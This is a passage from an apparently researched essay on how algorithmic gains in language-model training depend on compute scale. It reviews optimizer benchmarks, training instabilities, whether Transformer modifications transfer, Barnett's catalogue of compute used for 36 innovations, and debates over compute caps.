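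Whether an algorithm's advantage grows or shrinks with scale can therefore depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. Theory doesn't settle the question either. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), there are conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent, which would make the gain the same at every scale. Newer experiments aren't much closer to frontier scale than earlier ones. The scaling law in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) rests on runs of 1.9×10^18 to 8.1×10^20 FLOP, the largest of which is 3.6 orders of magnitude below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture-of-experts model.

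### Reinforcement learning

There is much less evidence for reinforcement learning, although developers now rely on it heavily to train models to reason. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from the research organization Forethought, reports that studies give clean curves of gain against compute for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), but none does for reinforcement learning.

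There is good reason to expect some scale dependence. In the usual method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeeded. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. With 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will get at least one correct answer on fewer than 1% of problems, while a model that succeeds one time in ten will do so on nearly all of them. A test on a weak model could therefore make this kind of training look worthless even if it would work well on a stronger one. Forethought also cites reports that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones under this training.

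Epoch AI's essay similarly suggests that training on human feedback and training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even though researchers could have had the ideas then. It also cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which improvements to reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve.

An algorithm's advantage probably changes with compute, but the rate is unknown, and none of the evidence above provides an estimate. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so an experimenter who changes the scale has to decide whether to change the size of that model, the amount of reinforcement learning, or both. The most important benefit may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which has no agreed measure.

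### Does the historical argument hold up?

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues is weakest in how far it extrapolates. By the usual rule, their largest runs took around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures lie five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The LSTM curve has to extend even further. If an LSTM needs 1,309 times as much compute as a Transformer run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, its curve has to hold up to 1.7×10^25 FLOP, some eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM they trained. Even the 29× figure seems to extend the LSTM curve a little past its data, since the fit puts the LSTM run it implies near 10^18 FLOP.

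Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, or about 0.006, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper put the total for the same period at 6,930×, about twice the current figure.

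The statistical error of the fit is much smaller than 0.006, so the main uncertainty is whether they trained both architectures equally well. They tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths in short trial runs, then fitted a smooth curve to the best rates. That is a fair effort, but results from Lourie and colleagues suggest that models this small need a much wider search. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap.

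Results from other studies are mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs in speech models, but several papers, including Hestness et al. (2017), found that exponents differ little between architectures. The Transformer's advantage probably does grow with scale, though the figure of 352× is much less certain.

Critics also object that the study tested only a few changes. Recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 combine many others. These include mixture-of-experts layers with hundreds of small experts, attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, training to predict several tokens at once, and the Muon optimizer, which one critic credits with a gain of about 2× on its own. Gundlach and colleagues reply that they set out to explain progress up to 2023, and that these changes came later or fall outside what they measured.

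That reply works for the historical claim. The two scale-dependent changes would make up less than half of the total gain, measured logarithmically, only if untested changes with constant gains multiplied to more than 500×. That would bring the total to 1.7 million×, far above the 22,000× that needed explaining. The objection is stronger against claims about progress since 2023, because nobody has run comparable tests on the newer changes.

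A subtler difficulty is that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. Take a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same recipe and differ only in compute, which grows every year. Their gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm hasn't changed, while their gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero. Both rates are correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the reference algorithm is named. The zero rate assumes that the gain over dense Transformers is constant. If Tian et al. or Krajewski et al. are right, that gain also rises with compute, and the reconstruction understates how much of past progress depended on scale.

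Better data is the main rival explanation for the size of the historical gains. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure what better text contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0×, and newer model recipes gave 3.7×.

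Both recipes in that comparison are Transformers, so the 3.7× excludes any gain from replacing LSTMs, which could be large. The ratio between the gains from data and from recipes may also differ at larger sizes. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, and that some recipe changes help only in long or large runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, helps less as compute grows, and with enough compute does worse than no filtering. If that holds for the best filtered collections, part of the twelvefold gain would disappear at frontier scale.

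## How often do small-scale gains survive at larger scale?

Even if two recipes improve at the same rate with scale, a gain from a small test may not appear in a large run. Developers may have measured the gain against a poorly tuned baseline, in which case tuning the baseline properly removes it at any scale. The new method may become unstable in large models or with large batches (a batch is the text a model processes between two parameter updates). Or the current recipe may already solve the problem the method addresses, so the method helps an older recipe but adds little to the current one.

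### Poorly tuned baselines

The most careful comparisons are of optimizers. AdamW, the standard optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (how strongly, and in which direction, the loss responds to that parameter) and of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the averaged gradient is M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V give the directions of the update and Σ gives their strengths, Muon uses UVᵀ as the update, so all directions have equal strength. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back.

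Researchers often claim that their new optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) got the same speedup from AdamW itself. They tuned only the learning rate of a recipe that several of those researchers had used as a baseline for models of about 100 million parameters.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. They changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and SOAP went from as much as 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where they were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon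 would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Giving every optimizer the same settings can also make a comparison unfair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that need tuning in a strong AdamW baseline and recommends giving each optimizer a similar tuning budget.

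Even careful teams can disagree about which optimizers work best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models of 124 to 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best in their tests at 720 million, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon outperformed MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, because they used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning at about 20,000 and 100,000.

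Rankings also depended on the length of the run. In the small-batch runs by Semenov and colleagues, a version of Muon was best after 1 billion tokens, but AdEMAMix overtook it in longer runs. If rankings change this easily at nearly the same model size, a ranking from either study is weak evidence about a run a thousand times larger.

### Instabilities that small tests miss

Developers use large batches to spread each training step over more chips. Small tests can't easily use batches as large because they train on far fewer tokens. Training a 300-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP, and with batches of 25 million tokens the run would end after 240 steps.

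Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) used that batch size as their baseline in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an NVIDIA study that goes up to 100 million tokens per batch. They found a fault in the published code for SOAP. To save time, the code recalculates SOAP's rotation only about every ten steps, and it leaves out the current gradient when it does. With large batches, the rotation lagged behind the gradients early in training. At 621 million parameters, the loss oscillated and then settled down, but at 8 billion the run diverged, meaning that the loss shot up and training failed. Recalculating the rotation at every step, with the current gradient included, fixed the problem.

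A warning sign was visible in the small run's full loss curve, but a developer who compared only final losses could easily have missed it.

In the same study, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same batch size on a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 5×10^22 FLOP. Muon also had the lower loss on a model with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active), this time with twice AdamW's batch size. Its average coding score there was higher (63.5 against 59.0), but its average math score was lower (80.8 against 84.0). This second comparison is less controlled because the Muon run also started with small batches and gradually enlarged them.

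These results make the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters seem less likely to matter in practice, but they don't test it directly. The prediction was for a model with 20 tokens per parameter, while NVIDIA's smaller model had about 1,000 per active parameter. Wen and colleagues themselves found that Muon and SOAP gain more with more data. Khona and colleagues also matched the size of the updates across optimizers instead of searching for each one's best learning rate, and they report differences in loss, not compute-equivalent gains. So Muon still had an advantage at 5×10^22 FLOP, but how much compute it saved is unknown.

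Researchers can sometimes reproduce the training instabilities of large models in small ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied one that other researchers had seen in a 22-billion-parameter vision model. In a Transformer's attention layers, the model compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others, and the resulting scores determine how much weight each token gets. If the scores grow too large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and training fails.

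Wortsman and colleagues produced the same failure in small models by raising the learning rate. The known remedy, QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before attention scores are computed, also worked in those models. Every run whose largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged. They plotted that score against model size and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model diverged when they trained it.

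This only works if the developer knows which quantity to watch, though Wortsman and colleagues did find one new problem by looking for trends. Gradients shrank as models grew, and once they were about as small as the constant AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero, the updates became too small. Reducing the constant from 10^−8 to 10^−15 improved the loss at 4.8 billion parameters.

### Do changes to the Transformer transfer?

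The best-known negative result comes from Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt more than 40 published variants of the Transformer in one codebase and trained them with the same settings, mostly at around 223 million parameters. Most of the variants did not help. Those that did usually were small changes (such as a new activation function that cut the loss from 1.838 to 1.789), made the model bigger or slower, or had originally been developed in that codebase.

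Fixed settings may have hurt some of the variants. To check, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, against 2.182 for the standard model. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all approved it. The study shows that gains often fail to carry over to someone else's code, but it can't show how often they fail at larger scale, because the models all used about the same amount of compute.

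For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, a product of automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The loss of Performer, which approximates attention to save compute, fell only from 2.23 to 2.16 when its size roughly tripled, while the standard model's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. Some of these changes in ranking may come from the way the team enlarged the models. They say they scaled the largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, poorly.

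Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The average scores of three baseline runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six changes helped by more than two standard deviations, six hurt, and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons, one or two can easily look good by luck. After a correction for this, only two of the six improvements remained, Softpick and HybridNorm.

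The team then trained 13 configurations at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm diverged with all three random seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Its gradients looked as stable as the baseline's just before the failure, so monitoring them would have given no warning. A gentler training recipe might have prevented this, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept the recipe fixed. The other five improvements still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

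Their order changed, though, and Softpick went from first place to sixth. The baseline was run only once at 3 billion parameters, and an unlucky run would have made all five look better. If the noise was as small as at 1.2 billion, it was too small to account for gains of this size.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against judging by loss alone. One change to attention raised the loss by 2.4% and cut the average benchmark score by 16 points. But on the invented curve used earlier, where the loss is 2.50 at 10^20 FLOP, a 2.4% increase is equivalent to losing 44% of the compute. A developer who converted losses into compute would have rejected the change without running a benchmark.

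### Overlapping improvements

In the same study, the gains from two changes overlapped at 3 billion parameters. QK-Norm alone added 1.4 points, and Selective Attention, which lets the model down-weight distracting tokens, added 1.1. A model with both gained 1.2 points, about half the sum. Zhao and colleagues trained each of these models once, so the exact shortfall is uncertain, but it is about three times what would be expected by chance, given their noise estimate.

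Similarly, Wortsman and colleagues found that once a model had QK-Norm and a second safeguard against instability, techniques such as longer warmup did little to widen the range of learning rates at which it trained stably. Gundlach and colleagues' four changes fit the same pattern, since their combined gain was well below the product of their separate gains.

A change can appear to fail at scale when its gain overlaps with that of other changes in the training recipe, because the large run usually uses the newest recipe and the small test may have used an older one. A developer can check for this by testing the change with the current recipe at the small size, since a gain that disappears there wasn't lost because of scale.

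### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss (3.28 on a set of web text) as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Contestants have cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes. At roughly 10^15 operations per second per chip, a record run now uses at most about 10^18 FLOP, so testing an idea takes very little compute. Weak baselines are also less of a problem, because each new entry has to beat a recipe that many people have already tuned. But the contest rewards whatever works in a tiny model and a very short run.

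Muon came out of this contest and has since been used to train some very large models, including Kimi K2. Contestants later saved time by calculating UVᵀ more accurately. Greater accuracy also helped at larger scale, where Khona and colleagues found that an exact calculation gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model. The contest code also uses QK-Norm and the activation function ReLU², neither of which was invented there, and both helped in Zhao and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter runs.

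Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, did more harm than good in the contest's short runs, and the original Muon had none. In longer runs without weight decay, some weights grow too large. Semenov and colleagues found that weight decay greatly improved Muon at 124, 210 and 720 million parameters, and they warn that the winners of short speedruns may not be the best choice for longer training runs.

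### Improvements found by AI agents

AI agents can run this kind of search without people. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. He left it running for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small open-source language model. According to Karpathy, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, all of which also worked on a 24-layer model. Together they reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

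Nanochat gets wider as it gets deeper, so a model with twice the layers has about eight times the parameters in those layers. Training it on proportionally more text takes about 64 times the compute. Several of the agent's changes corrected settings that Karpathy had overlooked, including some of AdamW's. Part of the 11% gain therefore came from properly tuning the baseline, which anyone could have done, and that part is weak evidence of whether agents can find new algorithms that scale.

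### What success rate does the evidence support?

All of these tests span a small range of compute. The table gives the compute ratio between the smaller and larger runs, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token where a study doesn't report compute.

| Test | Smaller and larger model | Distance (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, same amount of text | 0.4 |
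| Tay and colleagues, standard Transformer | 16 million and 2.9 billion parameters, same number of steps | 1.7 |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | 12 and 24 layers, text in proportion | 1.8 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, text in proportion | 1.9 |

Most published ideas already fail at small scale. In Zhao and colleagues' test, two to six of 19 changes helped at 1.2 billion parameters, depending on the threshold, and Narang and colleagues found a similarly small share. Ideas that pass a fair test usually still help at the next size up. Five of those six did at 3 billion parameters, as did all of the roughly 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found. Whether a change helps is more predictable than how much it helps. Muon's gain, for example, fell from 1.4× to 1.1×.

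None of this gives a success rate over four orders of magnitude of compute, let alone seven. Muon's advantage has survived about four, from the speedrun to NVIDIA's runs, but people chose it for large tests because it kept working, so it doesn't show how often other ideas survive. The rate from Zhao and colleagues can't be reliably extended that far either, because a sample of six ideas is too small to tell whether one idea in six or one in 50 fails with every 2.5-fold increase in compute. Over four orders of magnitude, 16% of ideas would survive at the first rate and 82% at the second.

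## How small were the experiments that introduced today's methods?

The methods in today's large models have been scaled up much further than in any of those tests. The Transformer, the AdamW optimizer and rotary position embeddings all came from papers whose experiments used less than 10^20 FLOP in total, which is less than a millionth of Grok 4's training compute. Some newer methods were first tested closer to frontier scale. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024 with experiments about 3,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run.

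These figures come from Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He describes his 2025 paper as the first empirical study of how much compute such innovations took to develop.

### Counting the compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models at release and had detailed training reports. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used, drawing on the reports for these two models and the three earlier models they were based on. The list excludes even famous papers if neither company built on them.

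For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added the estimates together. Some researchers sent him figures privately. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some ideas need a large cluster but hardly any total computation.

The experiments that introduced nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of FLOP. Eight of those nine methods are faster ways of doing the same calculation. ZeRO, for example, divides the optimizer's records among many chips so that no chip has to store them all. The trained model is mathematically identical, so a few training steps are enough to test the method, and nobody has to finish a run to check that the loss is no worse. Those steps still require a lot of hardware, and the ZeRO experiments used chips with a combined speed equal to about 50 H100s. The gap between the first test and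 frontier scale means little for methods like this, since there is no difference in loss to extrapolate.

### First-test gaps for eight methods

Several of the methods in the table below change attention. A Transformer splits attention into parallel heads and, while generating text, must store each head's keys and values for every earlier token. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Rotary embeddings encode each token's position by rotating its query and key. Of the others, SwiGLU is an activation function, DeepSeekMoE is a mixture-of-experts design with many small experts, and multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several tokens ahead.

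The compute figures are Barnett's totals for each original paper. The last three columns give the gap, in orders of magnitude, between each total and the compute used for Llama 3 405B (3.8×10^25 FLOP), DeepSeek-V3 (3.4×10^24) and Grok 4 (5×10^26). A dash means he doesn't list the method for that model.

| Method | Year | Experiments (FLOP) | Gap to Llama 3 | Gap to DeepSeek-V3 | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
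| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8×10^19 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10^19 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6×10^19 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6×10^20 | 4.8 | – | 6.0 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9×10^21 | 4.3 | – | 5.4 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2×10^23 | – | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6×10^23 | – | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9×10^23 | – | 0.9 | 3.1 |

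The Grok 4 column only compares sizes, because xAI has not published which of these methods Grok 4 uses. The other two columns are closer to first-test gaps, but neither model was the first large one to use the older methods. Developers had been training large Transformers for years before Llama 3, and DeepSeek-V2 already used latent attention.

The experiments varied widely in size. Among the 27 innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the median was 2.8×10^21 FLOP, or 5.3 orders of magnitude below Grok 4. The Transformer's gap, about seven orders of magnitude, is larger than is typical for the catalogue.

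### Single runs and missing experiments

These gaps are probably underestimates, because Barnett's figures are totals for whole papers. If the run that showed the method working used a tenth of the total, the gap is one order of magnitude larger than the one in the table.

The gap between the Transformer and Grok 4 is 7.8 orders of magnitude using Epoch AI's figure for a single run, and 7.1 using Barnett's total. The original paper estimates from chip time that the same model took 2.3×10^19 FLOP, which gives a gap of 7.3. A smaller model in the paper took 3.3×10^18 FLOP and did at least as well on one translation test as the best earlier system, which had used 7.7×10^19. If that smaller run was the first to show that the Transformer worked, the gap is 8.2.

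Researchers had presumably tried even smaller versions before that. Papers rarely describe these early trials or the ideas that failed, so Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The same researchers could probably have developed the innovations with less, so the figures aren't a lower bound on the compute required.

Counting the failed experiments would raise the total for research compute, perhaps by a large factor, but wouldn't change the first-test gap. Judging whether a small laboratory could have made the discovery requires both numbers.

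The catalogue omits all reinforcement learning and closed models, whose developers often work at the largest scales. A few entries are also not first tests. For example, DeepSeek's trials of multi-token prediction for DeepSeek-V3 are listed separately from the earlier paper that proposed the method, and they are better evidence about the last test before adoption.

### Is the gap widening?

Excluding the negligible cases, Barnett finds that the compute used to introduce an innovation has grown 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×). The computation chips provide per dollar has grown only about 1.3× a year, so spending on these experiments must have roughly doubled each year.

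The largest training runs have grown faster still, at 5× a year by Epoch AI's current estimate. The distance between a new method's experiments and the frontier of the same date should therefore widen each year by:

log10(5 ÷ 2.53) ≈ 0.30 orders of magnitude

At that rate, the gap grows by an order of magnitude in a little over three years. Barnett's confidence interval alone puts the annual growth between 0.17 and 0.43 orders of magnitude.

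The two growth rates also cover different periods. Barnett's oldest entry dates from 2014, and 22 of the 36 are from before 2023. With Epoch AI's longer-run figure of 4.4× a year since 2010, the gap widens by 0.24 orders of magnitude a year. Frontier growth may also slow. According to Epoch AI, training runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year, and on current trends they will reach the longest length that makes economic sense, around nine months, by about 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate with more chips, growth would drop from 5× to about 3.6× a year, and the gap would widen only half as fast.

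The 2.53× figure may also be too high. Eight of the 36 innovations are from 2024. Five of those came from DeepSeek and a sixth from Meta's own report on Llama 3, and both companies were testing their own ideas on large clusters. An idea that a small group tested with little compute and published in 2024 had very little time to get into a model released that year, so the catalogue probably misses it. One example is Muon, which neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-V3 used. Even the slowest record in the speedrun that produced Muon took at most about 2×10^19 FLOP. If the catalogue is missing recent ideas of this kind, experiments have grown more slowly than the estimated trend, and the gap is widening faster.

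Barnett projects that the median for new innovations will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, again excluding the negligible cases. At 2.53× growth a year, that implies somewhat under 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025, when Grok 4 came out. On this trend, a typical new method now starts about four orders of magnitude below the frontier, but this estimate extrapolates from the entries most likely to be unrepresentative.

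### What would a compute cap have blocked?

Barnett collected these figures to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' compute. He considers capping the total FLOP that a researcher or developer may use in a given period, for example 10^21 a month, and capping the hardware they may own.

He then counts how many innovations would have fit under each limit. A cap at GPT-2's training compute or at eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. If anything, he thinks his count overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully.

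With GPT-2 at 1.9×10^21 FLOP, 20 of the 36 innovations fit. Grouped-query attention misses by less than 1%. But the 20 are very unevenly spread:

| Group | Innovations | Fit under GPT-2's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same calculation, done more efficiently | 13 | 12 |
| All others | 23 | 8 |
| | | |
| Published before 2023 | 22 | 17 |
| Published in 2023 | 6 | 3 |
| Published in 2024 | 8 | 0 |

About half of the innovations in the catalogue fit under the cap, but most of these are engineering methods that leave the trained model unchanged. Of the innovations that could change what the model learns, only about a third fit, and none of the 2024 innovations do. The overall share would therefore be a poor forecast for a cap introduced today.

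The bottom row also doesn't prove that a cap would have stopped all eight. DeepSeek and Meta had plenty of compute and no reason to look for the smallest convincing experiment. The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable, although the Transformer, which fits easily under the cap, was probably worth more than most of the others combined. Barnett suggests that later work should compare the resources used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain.

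### Do the largest advances need large experiments?

Researchers disagree about whether a small experiment is enough to find an advance as important as the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which give a similar gain at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose gain appears mainly in large runs.

They put the Transformer in the second group, with an estimated gain of 20× to 50×. Mixture-of-experts (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (4.8× to 7×), in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, are in the same group. So is multi-query attention, an extreme form of grouped-query attention in which all heads share one set of keys and values. Layer normalization (a rescaling of the signal inside the network) and rotary embeddings are in the first group, at about 1.7× each.

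Henry Josephson, one of the paper's five authors, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He wrote that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute both to develop and to validate, and he credited compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. The paper's own estimates give a smaller share, 86% to 89% when measured by logarithms. The top of the range for mixture-of-experts is also shaky, since it comes from comparing the chip hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, which differ in many other ways.

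Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that the claim about development is false. The three largest advances the team discusses, which he takes to be the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, all came from experiments of about 10^19 FLOP. One H100 running at full speed could do that in about three hours. He estimated that this was roughly seven orders of magnitude less compute than the frontier runs of the time used, and it is 7.7 orders of magnitude less than Grok 4's training used. He also thinks the inventors probably found each idea with 5 to 100 times less compute and used the larger runs to confirm it.

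He is clearly right about the Transformer. The estimate of a 20× to 50× gain comes from the translation results in the original paper, where the models took between 3×10^18 and 2.3×10^19 FLOP, so seeing the gain didn't require a large run. This is consistent with Sanderson and colleagues, whose definition concerns the scale at which an advance pays off most. They add that researchers may often discover such advances in smaller experiments. Josephson's essay goes further than they do.

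Multi-query attention is a more unusual example because it is meant to make a trained model cheaper to run, not to lower its loss. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, the loss was slightly worse and training took about as long as before, but the part of the model that generates text ran 12 times faster. Greenblatt points out that anyone could have predicted the benefit for large models by arithmetic. A model with 64 heads normally stores 64 sets of keys and values for each token, but with multi-query attention it stores only one. Developers therefore don't need to test whether the change saves memory, though they still have to test how much it reduces quality.

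Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments provide little evidence for either side. The team trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and compared how many steps each variant needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
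| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The gains in the first two rows grow with size, as the team expected of compute-dependent methods. But the larger runs used only about 2.2 times as much compute as the smaller ones, a third of an order of magnitude. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined gain in the last row fell by almost half. Taken at face value, this means those methods also depend on scale, helping less as compute increases.

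Two of the reported gains are also inconsistent with the paper's definition. At 110 million parameters, the models with multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so their gains should be at least 1, not 0.93 and 0.96. Correcting this would strengthen the upward trend, but the trend would still be based on two nearby points.

### Why compute could still matter

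Greenblatt says his three examples, which he took from the team's work and didn't choose himself, are unrepresentative. They are unusually large single advances, which are easier to notice in a small experiment and more likely to hold over a wide range of scales. Barnett's catalogue supports this caveat, since its median of 2.8×10^21 FLOP is more than two orders of magnitude above 10^19.

Greenblatt also accepts that the versions in modern models probably came from bigger experiments. For example, among the methods for storing fewer keys and values, multi-query attention took about 10^19 FLOP in 2019, by his estimate. Grouped-query attention took 1.9×10^21 four years later, and latent attention took 1.6×10^23 the year after that. Each later method used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. It isn't known how much of the eventual benefit came from these later versions, or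 whether their inventors could have found them with small runs and careful extrapolation. Greenblatt thinks they plausibly could have.

Josephson had already answered a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He replied that leading developers now regard a test on dozens or hundreds of H100s as small, though few independent researchers could afford one. He added that tests of that size are probably large enough to reveal a compute-dependent advance. At 40% utilization, 100 H100s running for a week perform about 2.4×10^22 FLOP, which is 4.3 orders of magnitude below Grok 4's training compute. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether useful discoveries need 10^19 FLOP or 10^22, and neither side thinks they routinely need a run close to frontier size.

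Another reply is that compute matters even though people found these ideas in tiny experiments, because part of the measured progress came from larger runs and not from new ideas. Forethought estimates this effect using an earlier version of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. If every run had used only 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so without that switch the doubling time would be far longer.

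Forethought also argues that more compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scales that researchers would almost certainly notice. The advantage was smaller at 10^19 FLOP, so the inventors had to tune their models well to see it. A laboratory with little compute can still make such a discovery, but it has less room for mistakes.

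## How large was the last test before adoption?

The estimate of two orders of magnitude is a guess from a commenter in a 2025 online discussion about automating AI research. The commenter thought developers typically show that new training algorithms work using at least 1% of the final run's compute, but said they did not work at a leading AI company and had no first-hand evidence or concrete numbers.

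They argued that many ideas help in small runs and then fail in larger ones, especially when developers combine them with the rest of the recipe. They also quoted Douglas on testing ideas at several sizes and continuing to do big runs. This is good evidence that developers run large tests, but not of how large those tests are.

Greenblatt objected to a strong version of this view. If only experiments near the final size were informative, he argued, past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to future models trained with 10 or 100 times more compute, yet developers still use Transformers and mixture-of-experts. He also questioned why the size of today's largest runs should matter, rather than how close an experiment is to the compute that powerful AI will eventually need. The commenter replied that old gains accumulate, but that each new one takes more resources to find.

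Greenblatt's objection counts against the claim that small experiments teach researchers nothing about large runs. The guess is narrower. It is about what developers do before they commit to a large run, so it could be right even if every idea started in a tiny experiment. Developers of open models publish enough to check the guess for a few methods. They may also have run larger tests that they never described, so the published tests give an upper limit on the last-test gap.

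### Muon

Muon has the best-documented history. It first worked in the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, on a model with 124 million parameters and at most about 2×10^19 FLOP. Four months later, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a much larger test in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank with bigger models and more text, and Moonshot made two changes to Muon before using it in a long run.

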